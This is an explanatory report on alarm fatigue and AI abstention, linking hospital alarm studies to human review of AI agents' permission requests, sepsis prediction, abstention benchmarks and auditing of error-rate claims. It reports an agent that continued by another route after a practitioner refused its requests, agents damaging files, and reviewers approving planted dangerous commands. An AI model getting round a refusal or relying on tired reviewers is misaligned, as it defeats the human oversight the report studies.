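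HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports further results from the same team. Nurses took 5.5 minutes to respond when there had been no previous alarm and 10.7 minutes when there had been one. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of a shift. If those increases compound, a nurse takes about three times as long to respond after eight hours. But when the alarm signalled a potentially lethal rhythm, nurses came in 1.2 minutes. They were evidently sorting alarms by how likely they were to matter, which is sensible when almost all alarms are irrelevant. The researchers suggest that long-term exposure to useless alarms may matter more than the number in the past few hours. If so, the refund company can't restore its staff's attention by giving them one quiet week.

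*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of load more directly, in an experiment where 30 nurses and nursing assistants handled alarms alongside other tasks in a simulated ward. Half of them faced 18 alarms, and the other half faced 11 because the researchers had removed seven that needed no action. The group with 18 alarms responded to 68.9% of them and handled 9.5% of those incorrectly. The group with 11 responded to 86.7% and handled 2.6% of those incorrectly. The difference in errors is stronger evidence than the difference in response rates, because the first group may have skipped mainly alarms that needed no action. Eight alarms needed action in both conditions, and that group responded to about 12 on average.

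Not every study finds that load itself causes alarm fatigue. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and Nosal, 2017), primary care clinicians overrode more computer warnings when a patient had several at once, but overrides weren't related to the clinicians' overall workload or to how often they had seen the same warning. In the survey in *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, nurses' average fatigue score was 27.6 where fewer than 30% of alarms were useless and 35.4 where more than 70% were. Years of experience and the number of patients per nurse made no significant difference. These results suggest that a company should look at the share of false alarms and how they cluster, as well as the weekly total.

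### How people answer requests from AI agents

Coding agents ask for permission far more often than the refund agent would. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if only 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Better evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

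The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with alarm fatigue, but five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early in a session, which fatigue within the session can't explain. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. They may also have brought a habit of approving from earlier work. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the result suggests that the 90% recognition rate in the refund example could be very optimistic.

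How the agent asks probably matters too. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. A plan is easier to judge because it describes what the agent is trying to do, though people may also reject plans over taste. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effects clear. A request to run a short script can look routine even if the script deletes a folder.

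Review of finished work may weaken as well. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during the study, which had no direct measure of code quality, so some of the change may have been a justified increase in trust.

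### COMPOSER, a system that abstains by staying silent

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but a program that checks every patient every hour will raise many false alarms. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) reports that 3–4% of hourly checks in intensive care fall in the period before sepsis. If a program raises an alarm on 80% of these checks and 10% of the others, only 20–25% of its alarms are correct.

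Their system, COMPOSER, tries to avoid alarms on patients unlike those it learned from:

1. It takes the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data, and gives less weight to measurements that are many hours old.
2. A neural network condenses these data into a short list of numbers.
3. COMPOSER compares the list with two reference sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set, it computes a conformal p-value, which is low when the new patient is untypical of that set.
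4. If both p-values are 5% or less, it marks the patient "indeterminate" for that hour and makes no prediction. Otherwise, a second network estimates the risk of sepsis, and COMPOSER raises an alarm if the risk is above a threshold.

If the reference sets were random samples of past patients, exchangeability would ensure that COMPOSER set aside ordinary patients at most about 5% of the time. It actually set aside 14–25% of hourly checks. One likely reason is that the researchers chose the reference sets to favour records with accurate predictions and few missing values. The sets therefore describe the patients COMPOSER handles well, which is useful, but the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed.

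The researchers trained COMPOSER at one hospital system and tested it at another. Compared with a plain neural network, it raised 86% fewer false alarms in intensive care and 78% fewer in the emergency department. Across all the data, COMPOSER set aside about 20% of the hourly checks on patients without sepsis and 8% of those on patients with sepsis. In a typical group of patients, about 1% of those with sepsis had every check set aside during the period when an alarm would have been useful.

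Abstention may not explain all of the fall in false alarms, because the plain network also lacked the step that discounts old measurements. In intensive care at the second hospital, the share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. If false alarms fell by 86% while the system caught about as many cases, that share should have risen much more, so the alarms can't have been counted the same way for both measures.

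When a case is novel, COMPOSER sends no alert, whereas the refund agent should ask for help. This reduces the load on nurses, but it is reasonably safe only because nurses and doctors look for sepsis anyway. If a hospital treated the lack of an alert as a sign that a patient was well, the most unusual patients would get the least attention. Shashikumar and colleagues write that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low risk score. They suggest separating indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that staff could, for example, order further laboratory tests. They also suggest using a rise in the indeterminate rate as a signal to retrain the system.

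### Results after COMPOSER went into use

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, in two San Diego emergency departments. It produced 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses closed only about 6% of the alerts without responding, and for more than half they said they would notify a doctor immediately. Their responses stayed consistent over the five-month study. This fits the idea that people keep paying attention to rare alerts, though five months may be too short for habits to form when a nurse sees fewer than two alerts a month.

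With COMPOSER in use, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without it. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to about 22 lives. The study was a before-and-after comparison without randomisation, and the reduction was statistically significant at only one of the two sites. The death rate before COMPOSER was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the model's prediction that the rate would otherwise have risen. The study tested the whole alert system, so it can't show how much marking patients indeterminate contributed.

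*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of COMPOSER that adds a second check before some alarms. If the risk score is 0.75 or higher, COMPOSER raises an alarm directly. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the patient's notes for symptoms, and another program uses these to rank possible diagnoses. The system then raises an alarm only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the language model finds signs of a bacterial infection.

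In six weeks of live use with 754 emergency visits, false alarms fell by about three quarters, from 0.034 to 0.0086 per patient hour. The system still caught 70.8% of cases, and the share of alarms that were correct rose from 25% to 58%. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of the new system's false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so those alarms might still have been useful. The study didn't measure whether patients did better. The second check applies to patients with middling risk scores, so it also handles ambiguity, but it leaves open what staff should do about the indeterminate ones.

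### Reducing the load

A second check could also help the refund company. Claude Code's automated check has a fast first stage that wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage that reduced this to 0.4%. The second stage also raised the share of real unauthorised actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, in a sample of only 52. If a second check did equally well on the sensitive detector's 509 flags, about 32 would remain, and 8 of them would be real. That would beat the strict detector on both missed cases and false alarms. But a second check trained on the same past requests may classify the reseller's message as ordinary, as the agent did, and remove one of the few correct flags.

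The company could set a budget that lets the agent ask about only the 100 most suspicious requests a week. Zhang and colleagues build such limits into training by adding a penalty that grows while the system defers too often, and another that grows while it defers too rarely. The lower limit could be useful because their simulated experts need a few cases to warm up. If a shoe sale doubled the number of unusual-looking requests, a fixed threshold would double the number of flags, while a budget would keep the staff's workload the same.

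A budget works poorly when many novel requests arrive at once. If a battery recall brings 300 novel requests in one week, a budget of 100 checks leaves at least 200 unchecked, and acting on those would cost $400,000. The agent should therefore hold any requests left unchecked when the budget runs out, and the engineers should treat a budget that runs out early as evidence that conditions have changed.

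Ranking requests by stakes makes better use of the same budget. A request with a 2% chance of a $40 loss has an expected loss of 80 cents, less than the $5 fee, while one with a 0.5% chance of a $5,000 loss has an expected loss of $25. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Microsoft favours sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to people, and that Anthropic and Perplexity both name approval fatigue as a central weakness of asking about every action. Nurses interviewed for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* already rank by stakes when they are short of staff, answering alarms from emergency patients first.

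For novel cases, though, the apparent stakes can be misleading. For example, a thief who controls a customer's account may ask for a refund of only $30. It is safer to rank cases by the worst the action could do and whether anyone could reverse it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, recommends showing people whether they could recover from an action, and adding stronger warnings or a second confirmation when recovery would be difficult.

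Batching gathers several questions into one. It saves the most work when the cases share an answer, as with the reseller's forty orders, which staff can settle with a single decision. Otherwise, staff are interrupted less often but have just as much to read, and if a button approves a whole batch, they can pay twenty claims with one careless click. Batching also makes customers wait longer.

Silent periods suit alarms that repeat or resolve on their own. The 2021 COMPOSER tests assumed the system would stay silent about a patient for six hours after each alarm. Drew and colleagues recommend letting hospitals set a delay before some alarms sound. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study of newborn babies in Kenya, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, so a 30-second delay would have removed most of them. A delay wouldn't help with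 novel refund requests, because they don't resolve on their own. The company could still silence repeated flags about the same customer while staff review the first, as long as the agent doesn't pay that customer in the meantime.

### Measuring attention

All of these choices depend on how a, the share of novel requests that staff recognise, changes with load. With only ten novel requests a week, the company can't learn this from real cases, but it could plant test cases among the flags, as Anthropic did. If staff recognise 90 of 100 planted cases, the true rate for such cases is probably between 83% and 95%. Measuring the rate at two loads would give a rough value for d. However, planted cases add to the load. They may also be easier to recognise than requests nobody has foreseen, because the company has to invent them.

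*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends tracking how long reviews take. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or don't take longer for more complex cases, reviewers' attention may be slipping. The paper notes that rotation, breaks, planted cases and later audits still work when a reviewer is tired, because they don't rely on the reviewer's judgement at that moment. It also suggests removing productivity targets that discourage careful checking. For example, if a refund company paid staff by the number of flags they cleared, they would have a financial incentive to approve.

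### When nobody answers

Engineers have to decide in advance what happens when staff leave a question unanswered. For the refund agent, the safe default is to hold the payment. Similarly, Claude Code stops and asks a person if its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. If it is running where nobody can be asked, the program ends. A refusal must also stay in force. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

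With a safe default, flagged requests stay unpaid until someone reads them, so staff who have too many flags don't need to skim. If the sensitive detector raises 509 flags a week and staff read a random 100 carefully, they will stop only one or two of the nine novel requests, but the agent won't pay the others either. However, the backlog will grow by about 400 requests a week, nearly all from ordinary customers waiting for their money. The strict detector's 107 flags would create almost no backlog, so the company still has to match the number of flags to the time its staff have.

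Taking no action while waiting for a response isn't always safe. If a patient's heart has stopped and the first nurse doesn't answer the alarm, the hospital needs a rule that passes it to a second nurse, then a third, until somebody comes.

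## Testing an abstention rule on cases it was not calibrated for

If the refund company tests the agent on a random sample of old requests before using it, a good result shows only that the agent works on requests like those in the calibration data. To learn how the agent handles novel requests, engineers have to create some, either by withholding something the agent would normally have or by changing something that shouldn't matter.

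### Five ways to create an unfamiliar case

| Test | Invented refund example | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out a whole class | Remove all warranty claims from the training and calibration data, then test on them | High confidence on an unfamiliar kind of case |
| Split by time | Calibrate on requests up to June and test on later ones | Outdated rules and drifting scores |
| Remove the correct option | Take "refuse" off the list for requests that deserve refusal | Choosing the least bad option instead of abstaining |
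| Remove the evidence | Delete the courier record that settles a dispute | Confidence that doesn't depend on the facts of the case |
| Change the scene or wording | Rephrase the message or reorder the options | A score that depends on irrelevant details |

The right response depends on the test. If the correct option or the deciding evidence is missing, the agent should always abstain. If only the wording of the request has changed, it should decide as before. On cases from a held-out class or a later period, some of its answers may still be right, so engineers should measure selective risk and the answer rate instead of counting every answer as a failure.

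Holding out a class works only if engineers remove it before they train the model, fit the risk score and set the threshold. They can't be sure they have removed it from a language model's training, because the original training text may include material about a held-out class such as warranty claims.

The number of held-out classes matters more than the number of cases. Suppose the company holds out ten kinds of request in turn, with 100 examples of each, and the agent abstains on all 1,000. That is strong evidence about those ten kinds, but only ten observations of how the agent treats a new kind. Even if future kinds were random draws from the same source, the company could conclude from the exact binomial bound, with 90% confidence, only that the agent misses at most 21% of them.

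A split by time takes the least work, since the company already knows when each request arrived. It captures real changes that occur together, as they did when the supply-chain models lost coverage after the COVID-19 pandemic began. But it can test only changes that have already happened.

### Certified thresholds in nine changed settings

*SHIFT-JEV* compares abstention rules on several of these tests. The researchers fine-tuned two small Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on four tasks in which the model chooses from a list, such as sorting news stories by topic. They calibrated the rules on those tasks and two others, then tested them in nine changed settings:

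- three new tasks, which were identifying a bank customer's request from 77 types, sorting financial tweets into 20 topics, and answering exam questions
- two sets of news stories with different proportions of each topic
- one set of requests to a digital assistant, half of them outside the listed types, with "none of the above" as an option
- three sets of familiar questions with the options reordered, reworded or joined by a near-duplicate

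Three training runs per model gave 27 tests of each rule. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among answered cases.

| Rule | Smaller model: tests over target | Answer rate | Error rate | Larger model: tests over target | Answer rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets, answering if one option remains | 14 | 54% | 24.5% | 9 | 74% | 12.1% |
| Certified threshold on top probability | 15 | 43% | 16.0% | 5 | 56% | 7.7% |
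| Certified threshold on a learned score | 5 | 38% | 6.4% | 3 | 56% | 4.8% |
| Full system | 4 | 33% | 5.2% | 6 | 60% | 6.2% |

The learned score predicts errors from the model's probabilities and the number of options. The full system adds further signals and switches to a stricter threshold when an input looks unfamiliar. The certified thresholds all come from the Learn-then-Test method at 90% confidence. If conditions had not changed, the error rate should exceed its target in at most about 3 of 27 tests, apart from chance variation in the test samples. The learned score came close to that, although nothing guaranteed it under the changed conditions. Conformal sets, which don't limit this error rate, did much worse.

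These counts are less precise than they appear, because all three runs used the same test questions. The average error rates also favour cautious rules, since the paper records an error rate of zero wherever a rule answered no questions.

The learned score ranked errors hardly any better than the top probability. The researchers suggest that it still did better because a single threshold on the top probability doesn't carry over from a task with two options to one with 77. This advantage may not extend to other models. Without fine-tuning, the top-probability threshold met the target in every setting on the larger model while answering about half the cases, but the full system could not certify any threshold.

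For some tasks no threshold would have worked. On the bank requests and financial tweets, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's answers were wrong 30–60% of the time. Even with a separate threshold for the tweets, set using 160 labelled examples, the larger model answered only 22 of 300 test tweets and got six of those wrong.

When the researchers lowered the target to 5%, the full system never exceeded it. But it answered none of the changed cases with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. In five of the six runs, it answered no ordinary cases. The calibration data contained only 60 to 350 answered cases, so a threshold could pass only if its observed error rate was below about 2–3%. In one run, the strictest threshold failed and ended the search, although some later thresholds would have passed.

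Accuracy fell little in the settings with different topic proportions, but monitors that used confidence or distance from familiar inputs detected at most 1% of these changes. A monitor that compared how often the model chose each option with the model's earlier rates detected 95% of them with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one.

### When the correct option is missing

In a separate test, *SHIFT-JEV* removed the correct option, so every remaining answer was wrong. The full system abstained on only about 40% of these items with either model. For the larger model, the rate ranged from 14% to 72% across runs. In one run with the smaller model, the system abstained on 42% of items with the correct option missing and 50% of items with the options merely reordered, so abstention did not indicate that the correct option was missing. The check for unfamiliar inputs didn't help because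 it uses only the text of the request, which hadn't changed. A refund agent with the same weakness would pay or refuse most of the requests from hijacked accounts.

Much larger models also have difficulty with this test. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with and without the correct answer. Removing the answer raised every model's abstention rate, but by at most 11 percentage points, and only two of the increases were statistically significant. Abstention rates varied far more between models, ranging from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra when the correct answer was included.

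Astra therefore abstained on about 74% of the questions that had no correct answer. That would look good to anyone who hadn't seen the 63%. Engineers should always run both versions of such a test, because an agent that abstains on everything scores perfectly on the version with no correct answer.

### Robots on new tasks and in changed scenes

Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at unfamiliar ones. Its detector computes a failure score from the model's internal features throughout an attempt. When the score passes a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over. The researchers set the threshold by conformal calibration on successful attempts at familiar tasks. This limits how often the detector interrupts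 a successful attempt, as long as new attempts resemble those used for calibration, but it doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses.

The researchers tested the detector on whole tasks left out of its training, and repeated the simulated tests with three different choices of held-out tasks. The table gives the average AUROC (0.5 is chance) in simulation.

| Method | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks |
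|---|---|---|
| New detector, two versions | 0.81–0.82 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Distance to the nearest known successes and failures | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Distance that allows for how features vary together | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The methods perform almost equally well on familiar tasks, and only the held-out tasks show which one to prefer. The researchers attribute the new detector's advantage to its neural network, which they believe learns more abstract signs of failure than distances between raw features can capture. However, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) point out in *FailureSpot* that the detector's alarms can come too early or too late, because its training labels mark every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, even while the robot is still behaving normally.

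In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of detector under harder conditions, with new objects, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions. They also built an improved version by adding attempts with changed scenes and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of failures the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

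| Robot model | Original detector | Improved detector | Always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The improved detector scored higher than the original in every row, but with π0 on the real robot, both scored well below a rule that always predicts failure. That rule catches every failure, so its F1 score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of its alarms were correct, which is also the share of attempts that failed. The rule would be useless in practice because the robot would never finish a task. F1 doesn't reflect this, since it doesn't count successful attempts that are correctly left alone.

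The scores are also averages over nine thresholds, and the best threshold may have done much better than the average. Still, anyone testing an abstention rule should compare it with always acting and always abstaining, weighting mistakes and interruptions by how much harm each actually does.

The original calibration data for π0 on the real robot included only 14 successful attempts. Adding changed scenes helps most when the next change resembles them, and Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may still fail on other changes. Some kinds of change in the test, such as clutter, were also in the added data. To measure how the detector handles unforeseen changes, engineers would have to keep at least one kind of change out of training and calibration entirely.

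### When the evidence is missing

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tests whether a model's confidence falls when it has less evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first from up to 18 still frames and then from six. The system abstained when the model's stated confidence was below 0.71.

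| | Up to 18 frames | Six frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate when answering everything | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Answer rate with the threshold | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk with the threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Median stated confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When two thirds of the frames were removed, leaving six of 18, the system answered fewer questions and its selective risk stayed the same, so the threshold still worked. Ortiz concludes that confidence doesn't follow the evidence, because average confidence fell by only 3%. But confidence should fall with accuracy rather than with the number of frames, and six frames were often enough to answer correctly. In the paper's main example, the model correctly explained how one dog held another down with 18 frames but not with six. Its confidence in the wrong answer was 0.70, which was low enough that the system would have abstained.

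Better evidence for Ortiz's conclusion comes from a test in which the model received frames from only the first half of each video. Its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the average probability of its chosen answer fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 5 points to about 9.

A stricter test uses questions for which no answer is justified. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones that show whether a model abstains too often. Some of the unanswerable questions omit a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when the dose of a drug depends on it. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer, depend on opinion, leave the user's intention unclear or concern events after the model's training. *AbstentionBench* creates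 some of these questions by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

Among the 20 models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, size made almost no difference to abstention. Training two models to reason step by step lowered their abstention rate by 24% on average. These models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. The language model used to judge whether each response was an abstention agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

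Those models are now out of date, but similar problems appear in later tests. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), frontier models abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of questions with missing information, although they usually answered the complete questions correctly. Training a model to abstain made it better at detecting missing information, but it still sometimes answered after detecting that information was missing.

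*TIAR* (2026) compares newer models on small samples from AbstentionBench. On questions whose answers had changed since training, Gemini 3 abstained on 20% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 73%. All of Gemini's abstentions were justified, compared with 77% of Claude's. On mathematics problems with missing information, both models abstained on 62% and never abstained needlessly. Because a model can do well on one kind of test and fail another, a single abstention score is a poor guide to how it will behave in a new situation.

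### Agents that should stop

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 agents on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version the agent should complete and one where it should stop. No agent's combined score for the two versions passed 60%. On average, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher on the versions agents should complete than on those where they should stop. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, at 91.7% against 43.6%. Agents found missing information harder to detect than a missing tool.

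The prompt can change these results greatly. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), two models that plan actions for robots abstained on about 12% and 19% of the tasks where they should have. A more defensive prompt raised the rates to 82% and 92%. This makes prompting worth trying first, as long as engineers check that the robot still carries out ordinary tasks. A test result therefore applies only to the prompt used in the test.

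Training can help too. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for saying "I don't know", though less than for a correct answer. Simply adding this reward to standard training could produce a model that always abstained. A model that abstains almost every time rarely tries anything else, so training gives it little signal to change. The researchers therefore used an objective that keeps pushing the model towards correct answers even when they are rare.

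On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced the share of problems answered wrongly from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share answered correctly fell by only 3.1 points. If the model had previously attempted every problem, it now got about 18% right and 9% wrong and abstained on the rest, so a third of the answers it gave were still wrong.

### Questions for an auditor

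If a supplier tells the refund company that its agent has a guaranteed error rate of at most 1%, an auditor should first ask which error rate the supplier means. For example, a model might answer 68 of 100 questions correctly, get 16 wrong and abstain on the other 16. Its wrong answers are 16% of all questions, 19% of its answers, and 50% of the questions it didn't get right. The last figure is often called a hallucination rate.

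The choice of measure can change which model looks best. Artificial Analysis' page of results for current models, *All evaluations*, shows Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy on a test of factual knowledge, Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, and Gemini 4 Carbon with the best combined score that penalises wrong guesses. Published figures can also change quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI revised the hallucination rate on its launch page for Astra from 4.2% to 2% within hours. The auditor therefore needs to know how the measure is defined, which test set was used and exactly which version of the model was tested.

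The auditor should ask which cases the average includes. In *SHIFT-JEV*, the top-probability threshold on the larger model had an average error rate of 7.7%, below the 10% target, but its error rate exceeded the target in 5 of 27 tests. The supplier should report the worst group as well as the average, with the number of answers used to calculate each. Ortiz leaves out any threshold with fewer than 50 answers, because an error rate measured on so few is too uncertain.

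Any report of an agent's error rate must also give its answer rate. The auditor should ask for the answer rate on changed cases too, because an agent can stay within its error limit there by answering nothing.

The auditor should next check when the calibration cases arrived, who decided the right answers, and whether the supplier also used the cases to choose the score or the threshold. If the cases date from before the company shortened its return period, some of their labels are now wrong. The auditor should also check the number of cases, because certifying a 1% error rate at 90% confidence takes at least 230 answered cases without a mistake.

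Finally, the auditor should ask which kinds of unseen case the supplier tested, and whether the engineers knew about them while building the system. Preferably, the auditor should choose the kinds and keep them secret. If the agent abstains on all 45 requests of one secret kind, the auditor can be 90% confident that it would act on at most 5% of requests of that kind. *SHIFT-JEV* states that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, and instead reports how often each rule exceeded its target. A supplier that claims a guarantee for every novel case should be required to state the assumption behind it.
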